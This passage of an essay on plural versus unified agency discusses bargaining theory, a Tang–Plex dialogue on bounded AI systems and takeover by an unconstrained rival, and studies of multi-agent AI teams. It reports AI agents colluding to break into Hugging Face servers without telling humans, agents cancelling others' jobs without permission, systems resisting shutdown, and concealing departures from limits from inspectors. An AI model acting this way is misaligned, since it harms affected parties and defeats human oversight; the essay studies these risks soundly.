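The benefits of disunity are easiest to see when a group faces the same decision repeatedly. Suppose the three voters choose a new use for the lot every year. A group that maximizes total utility chooses A every time, so voter 2 always gets nothing. The table compares this with taking turns.

| Average per year | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
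| A every year | 10 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| A, B and C in turn | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 15.7 |

Taking turns lowers the group's total utility by about 8% but keeps voter 2 from losing every year. It also limits the damage if the utility figures are wrong, since a group that always chooses A would repeat the same mistake every year.

However, inconsistency alone doesn't produce this benefit, because a cycle might let the same chair choose C every year. The voters also need to agree to take turns and keep to that agreement. Plurality compares a healthy society to a system between rigid order and chaos, and treats both extremes as threats.

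### Coalitions that remain coalitions

Ngo's coalitional agent falls between a crowd and a single maximizer. He developed the idea while asking what will happen to the goals of advanced AI systems, but he also applies it to people and countries. The parts of a coalitional agent have their own goals and bargain over how the whole should behave. The agent tries to make its goals more orderly over time, but the parts can protect bargains they have already struck. Ngo thinks that people do this when they respect the wishes of their younger selves, and that the United States has done it by balancing states' rights against the benefits of central power.

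Such a coalition could plan and act like a group agent while its members kept their own goals. Enforcement is the weak point. Ngo acknowledges that an agent may face great pressure to break a commitment its earlier self made, especially if that self was badly mistaken. He hopes a kind of symmetry will help, because an agent that breaks its past promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones.

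*Hierarchical Agency* sets a stricter standard, calling for a theory in which the whole and its parts are both agents. Voting is its example of what would fall short, because the voters are agents but the result is only a contract. Weyl and Tang's rules mostly produce contracts in this sense, which may be an advantage for a society in which no group has final authority.

Ngo draws on Scott Garrabrant's argument that a group may reasonably reject the independence axiom, a standard assumption behind expected utility. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should also prefer it as the backup for another plan.

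Under Garrabrant's alternative, a group multiplies together its members' expected utilities from each plan and chooses the plan with the largest product. For the empty lot, every option gives somebody 0, so each product is 0. Choosing at random among the three options gives the voters 5.3, 4.7 and 5.7 on average, for a product of about 141. The group therefore prefers the random choice to any of its possible results, which an expected utility maximizer never does. The method also depends on where each person's utility scale begins. Bargaining theorists usually set the zero at what a person would get without a deal, which favors people who would do well without one.

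The method violates independence. For example, suppose a town has an 80% chance of winning a grant for a station in its western district. If it doesn't get the grant, it must choose between a library in the west and a park in the east.

| Result | Utility for the east | Utility for the west | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Library | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Park | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Plan: station if possible, otherwise library | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
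| Plan: station if possible, otherwise park | 1.6 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

If the town had to choose only between the library and the park, it would choose the library. But it prefers the park as a backup plan, because the west already has a good chance of getting the station.

Suppose the town chooses the park as its backup and then loses the grant. If it decides afresh, it will prefer the library and might pay an outsider a fee to change the plan, although it could have planned for the library at no cost. It can avoid this by keeping to its original plan. Decision theorists call an agent that does this updateless. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent can drop the axiom without being irrational or exploitable, and that the agents most content with how they decide may be those that violate the axiom.

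In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that a system acts like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. The other would say that it acts like an agent "with respect to you". By the amended standard, a town that kept its plan would look like an agent to outsiders, even if its two districts had different goals.

The west, however, would have good reason to demand a new vote. If a QV election were held after the grant failed, the west would have 5 units at stake in the library and the east only 3 in the park, so the library would win. QV doesn't take earlier bargains into account, so a coalition that wanted to honor them would need something else, such as a constitution, a court or a strong habit of keeping its word.

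### The case for merging

Critics of these intermediate positions reply that efficient bargainers would merge into one maximizer. They argue that members who can agree on any option, or on any random draw among the options, have no reason to settle for one agreement if another would be better for some of them and worse for none. When draws are allowed, every agreement that can't be improved in this way provably maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The members could therefore get the same result as any efficient deal by handing the decision to a single agent with the right weights.

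The draw for the empty lot seems to be a counterexample but isn't one. Give the voters weights of 29, 41 and 42.

| Option | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| A | 29 × 10 + 42 × 7 = 584 |
| B | 29 × 6 + 41 × 10 = 584 |
| C | 41 × 4 + 42 × 10 = 584 |

A maximizer with these weights is indifferent among the three options, so it would be willing to draw lots but has no reason to insist on it. If voter 1's utility from A rises from 10 to 10.1, A's weighted sum rises to 586.9 and the maximizer chooses A every time. Voter 2, who gets nothing from A, could foresee this and refuse to merge.

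Defenders of merging can answer that such exact ties are unusual. Members who can divide money or land, and who value each extra unit less than the one before, can usually find a compromise that gives everyone something. A small change in utilities then shifts the compromise only slightly, and the members don't need a draw. This answer works well for a budget, but less well for a choice between a library and a park on the same lot.

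Members also have a reason to lie about their utilities to get a better deal, and a member who expects to lose may back out. Members can't foresee every decision the merged agent will face, so it may be easier to agree on a procedure, such as voting, taking turns or letting one person cut the cake and the other choose, than to agree on weights. People who favor merging tend to think sufficiently capable bargainers would overcome these obstacles. Ngo thinks the obstacles are signs that the theory of the single maximizer leaves out something important.

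Even where the merging argument succeeds, it shows only that an outsider could describe an efficient agreement as maximizing a weighted sum, not that the members have created a body that holds this goal and acts on it. Economists can describe an ideal competitive market in the same way, although none of the traders pursues the weighted sum or would defend it if the market changed. Members could likewise reach an efficient agreement through a contract they enforce on one another.

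But a group without a common decision-maker has to keep finding and enforcing such agreements as circumstances change. The more effort this takes, the more its members may gain by handing their decisions to one agent, provided they can trust it to keep the original bargain.

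## Whether plural cooperation can survive a unified rival

A group whose members keep separate goals can cooperate well and still lose to an agent with only one goal. For example, four villages might share a river by negotiation for generations, then lose water to a single-owner company upstream that buys more pumps every year. In 2025 Tang discussed the AI version of this problem with a researcher known as Plex, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), and the two edited the transcript together before publishing it.

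### One steward for each community

Tang would like communities to rely on many small AI systems rather than one powerful one. Tang calls each system a kami, after the local spirits of Japan's Shinto religion. A river's kami looks after the river and does not try to run the forest. Tang describes the kami as dealing with one another without an overlord and settling conflicts at the most local level possible, which is Weyl's principle of subsidiarity.

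A kami, or spirit, stays with its river by nature, but engineers would have to design an AI system to stay local. Tang would cap each AI kami's computing power, give it an end date, and require the community's consent before it takes on anything new. A kami set up after a flood might spend six weeks helping residents claim emergency money, then pass its records to the city's housing office and shut down. Tang thinks the most dangerous kind of system is one that resists shutdown by finding new reasons to be useful.

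The kami belongs to the "6-Pack of Care", six principles that Tang developed at Oxford with Caroline Green. The principles draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who describes care as noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and checking with the person whether the help worked. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with" others, which Tang and Green call solidarity and apply to AI by rewarding cooperation. They add a sixth principle, symbiosis, which keeps each system local, limited and temporary. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the principles as a complement to technical alignment research.

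Tang offered an early example from Taiwan in a January 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira (Shapira and Tang, 2026). People there report new kinds of scam advertisement to a public website. An AI system recognizes the familiar kinds, asks the celebrity pictured whether the advertisement is genuine, and has the fakes taken down automatically.

### How a bounded system loses

Plex starts from the idea that a more capable agent sees further ahead and can steer toward situations in which it will have still more influence. If some agents are far more capable than people, influence will concentrate among them. Tang had already granted part of this, saying that by default an agent that maximizes beats agents that satisfice, meaning that they stop once a result is good enough.

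This can happen without violence. Suppose ten AI-run companies start at the same size, and each earns 20% on its capital every year. Nine of them spend a quarter of their earnings on the communities they serve and grow by 15%, while the tenth reinvests all its earnings and grows by 20%. In the 52nd year, the tenth overtakes the other nine combined. If the companies earned 20% every month instead, this would take a little over four years. The nine keep growing, so they are in danger only if the tenth can use its size against them, for instance by outbidding them for land and electricity. Plex expects it would.

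A rule that every company must look after people would not solve the problem. Plex's example comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AI "Minds" run enormous spaceships with people on board. If every ship had to carry 100,000 conscious humans, Minds competing for power would meet the rule using as few resources as possible.

Plex also doubts that limits on a system would last. A capable system that can shape its own development tends to become more capable and more influential, whatever its task. AI systems help to build their successors, and any generation might lose something that had kept the previous one safe. People would also loosen the limits. Someone who wants an AI to build a billion-dollar company on its own will prefer a system with fewer restrictions, and so will investors.

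Departures from boundedness are a matter of degree, and Plex thinks they are much easier to hide than to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 1% chance each year of detecting what the tenth company is doing. The company then has about a 60% chance of overtaking the others before anyone finds out. If the yearly chance of detection is 10%, its chance of doing so falls below 1%. Poor detection also weakens penalties. If inspectors catch the company one year in ten, they must take about 42% of its capital each time to cancel its advantage on average, and if they catch it only one year in fifty, even taking all of its capital is not enough.

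Nobody has to plan this. Companies and officials hand one decision after another to AI systems because it is convenient and helps them win, and no single step looks like a violation. Plex thinks the whole process could take only a few years.

The bounded systems therefore need what Plex calls a "unified top-level system for punishing defectors". Plex considers the Culture a fairly successful utopia because it has one. The Minds are separate, but they would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive, so Plex counts them as a kind of singleton. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single top-level decision-making order that no rival can overturn. Tang meant the kami to make such an order unnecessary.

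### Mitochondria, wheat and Freon

Tang's most ambitious reply draws on symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into a new one. Our cells descend from a microbe that took in another microbe. The descendants of the one taken in, the mitochondria, now supply our cells with energy. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas had just presented a theory of this process at a conference in Kyoto. Tang hopes people and AI systems could combine in a similar way, into something that looks like one agent from outside and many from inside.

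Plex answered that the larger agents would do better by dropping the human part, which would be "an unnecessary appendage in the wider game". The biology only partly supports Tang. A cell keeps its mitochondria because it would die without them. But over time, most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, so they can't leave the cell or control where it goes. A merger would protect people only as long as the AI systems needed them.

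Tang also relies on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that wheat and other crops domesticated the farmers who grew them. Farmers are far faster than plants, yet they have tended them for thousands of years. Tang sees this as an example of how "a slower community can align a faster community". Shapira objected to the argument in their debate, saying that today's apples are very different from their ancestors and that people may one day print apples without seeds or DNA. Tang took this as a warning against optimizing for any single measure, such as taste. Shapira expects companies to sell AI that optimizes in this way.

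A more practical reply concerns technology that favors defense. Buterin calls the program of speeding up its development d/acc, where the d can stand for defense, decentralization or democracy. If protecting a community became much easier than attacking it, a small one could live beside a stronger rival, and Tang thinks the problem of rogue actors would be almost trivial. Until then, Tang would establish norms among the communities that can defend themselves and rely on the larger players to enforce those norms on everyone else. Plex doubted that the larger players could tell who was breaking the norms. Shapira compared local defenses in a nuclear war to wearing a hard hat on an island. Taiwan's scam filters are useful, but they work against criminals who are no more capable than the defenders.

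Tang's precedent for a worldwide limit is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the refrigerant Freon. Plex thought companies had given up Freon because they had good replacements and it cost them little. Tang replied that the replacements were known but underdeveloped, and that the deadline forced companies to invest in them. Even if Tang is right about the history, refrigerators still work without Freon. But if Plex is right that bounded AI systems earn much less than unbounded ones, countries that limit AI will have to keep giving up money and power. Plex knows of no technology of comparable economic and strategic importance that people have held back.

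They also disagreed about how much moral knowledge a safe system needs. Tang suggested publishing local measurements of things like polarization, so that it would be obvious when AI systems drifted away from what people want. Plex expected a powerful system to keep every measurement looking good while harming people in ways nobody had thought to measure. Making a reliable list of measurements might first require solving moral philosophy.

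Tang thinks this is hard only at a universal scale. A river's kami has to know what is good for one river and the people who use it. Plex found that plausible, but feared that every local choice could look good while the system as a whole moved toward something terrible. If twenty towns each let an AI system run their police because it reduces crime there, no town has made an obvious mistake, but together they may have given one supplier control of every police force in the region. Tang's answer was to pass such questions up to a slightly higher level when necessary, "but never at the very top level".

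### Where they agreed

Plex and Tang agreed that people who cannot yet align the systems that recommend posts on social media should not move on to far more powerful ones. Both would be pleased if humanity became coordinated enough to notice that it could not safely go further, and stopped. Tang also accepted the core of Plex's argument, which is that a community, however well it governs itself, will lose to an "ironclad" rival that devotes no resources to tending its own community, unless somebody can punish that rival.

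Plex then summed up their shared aim as a stable system at the top that prevents very bad things and leaves plenty of freedom beneath it. Tang did not object, although this is hard to reconcile with settling nothing at the top. The two are compatible if the top level enforces a few prohibitions and leaves all other moral questions to the levels below.

In a closing comment, Plex still expected powerful AI to be safe only with a unified theory of alignment that works at any level of capability. But Plex also ranked Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches anyone had taken, because it might help people find such a theory.

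### One enforcer or many

Whether a few enforced prohibitions amount to a singleton depends partly on the definition. Bostrom's includes a democratic world government and even a set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement. Tang's kami would need a singleton in that sense. But Weyl and Tang mainly object to giving a society one objective, and a ban on certain AI systems doesn't determine whether a town builds a library or a pool. By the three tests for a group agent, the enforcers of such a ban could act and would have to protect the ban from repeal, but their common goals would be narrow.

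Separate bodies can enforce a rule without merging. Elinor Ostrom describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let families send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half of each fine. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals it banned with countries that had not joined, which put pressure on those countries without a world government. Arrangements that rely on goodwill have a worse record. Under the Articles of Confederation, the US Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay, and they often didn't.

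These successes depended on violations being visible. Anyone can count cows, and in 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned ozone-destroying gas were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI system's goals can't be observed in this way.

The enforcers also need time. In the example of the ten companies, the nine are jointly stronger than the tenth for 51 years, but their combined strength helps only if they find out before the 52nd. Tang told Shapira that disasters will happen first on a small scale and that communities can learn from them, as Taiwan learned from SARS before COVID-19. Shapira agreed that this would work if people had decades for trial and error, but expected AI systems to improve themselves too quickly.

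Punishment also burdens those who carry it out, so each of the nine would rather leave it to the other eight. The free-rider problem of the public park therefore applies to punishment too. Ostrom thought it important for governments to recognize a local group's right to make rules, and Törbel could rely on a surrounding state if its own arrangements failed, but the world as a whole has no surrounding state.

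Plex's argument therefore supports unity on enforcement. The enforcers must agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and act together when they find one, but the argument doesn't show that they need to share any other goal. The greater danger for pluralists is that this unity spreads. A coalition that can confiscate 42% of a company's capital can use the same power in disputes unrelated to AI, and members who trade favors across many subjects come closer to the merger that efficient bargaining is supposed to produce.

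### How groups of AI agents perform

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how well groups of AI agents cooperate, but neither included a hostile rival. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving people who have to share something. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The 77 scenarios involved researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging meals or trips. The table shows how close two of Anthropic's models came to the best possible result in the first three tasks.

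| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For meals and trips, the researchers checked whether the final order honored one person's request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

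The separate agents failed in several ways. When groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank one another's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. In the meal and trip tasks, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached it.

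An overseer helped in some tasks but was not always necessary. With a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight used the computing budget better than the coordinator did. The clinic had no lead, but better instructions to every agent, such as not to put off an urgent patient by offering an alternative, raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's rate. For meals and trips, allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference. A check that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

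These results support Tang's hope that shared rules can replace an overlord. But the researchers wrote the rules and controlled the platform, so no agent could refuse the check on unread messages. Paliskara and colleagues warn that groups of agents that form on their own may have neither a lead nor good instructions. In the computing and code tasks, the researchers also scored each group by the total value of its finished work, the kind of single measure that Weyl and Tang distrust.

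A kami is shared by a community rather than assigned to one person. Tang told Shapira about a family of four who each plan a trip with their own flattering AI, quarrel, and end up on four different trips. Tang would give such a family one AI to share, like the coordinator in the study. The study therefore favors Tang's design within a community. Between communities, each kami would be in the position of the study's separate agents, which suggests that they will cooperate poorly unless somebody supplies good rules.

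*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that all had the same goal. A manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times and compared the results with a single agent's.

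With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on the other.

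Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis adjusted for those three behaviors. This explanation fit the news task less well.

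Group chats, mutual reviews, and instructions for every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification and one programmer with the authority to fix any part of the program.

The teams in this study were united and still did worse, so a common goal does not guarantee safety. The lesson for Tang is that when each kami looks after its own river, a harm that falls between rivers may be nobody's job. But the successful remedy gave one agent a single duty and the power to cross boundaries to carry it out, much like a body that enforces a few common rules, without putting that agent in charge of everything. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and no agent had a reason to resist the safety lead, as a defector would have.

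### Reversible and irreversible harm

At a public event in August 2026, recorded in the speech archive SayIt (2026), Tang described a more serious failure to speak up. In Tang's account, AI agents at OpenAI used an internal message board to persuade one another to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A few agents did not take part, but none of them told a human. Tang thought that Hugging Face could probably repair the damage, but that a similar attack on a hospital would be far more serious.

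Tang answered that reversible and irreversible harms should be treated differently. People should be free to experiment, as engineers were on the early internet, and let good ideas spread when they can undo their mistakes. For mistakes they can't undo, they need common institutions that would test AI systems before release and keep public records of which version is running, who authorized it, and where people can appeal. A similar arrangement, in which a few prohibitions apply to everyone and most decisions stay local, would reconcile Tang's views with Plex's.

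The following month, in a Japanese television interview (*2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*), Tang (2026) said that AI people know to be safe and useful, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for AI nobody understands should go to those safe uses instead. Tang added that AI with one purpose, such as folding proteins, is much easier to check than AI that can do anything and decides for itself what to do.

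This is the best reply so far to Plex's point about concealment. Inspectors can check a river's kami against a short list of things it should be doing, and a large data center is harder to hide than a change in a system's goals. But somebody still has to decide which kinds of AI nobody understands, track where the computing power goes, and redirect it even if its owners object. Several governments could share that work, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, but together they would need the power Plex asked for to punish defectors.
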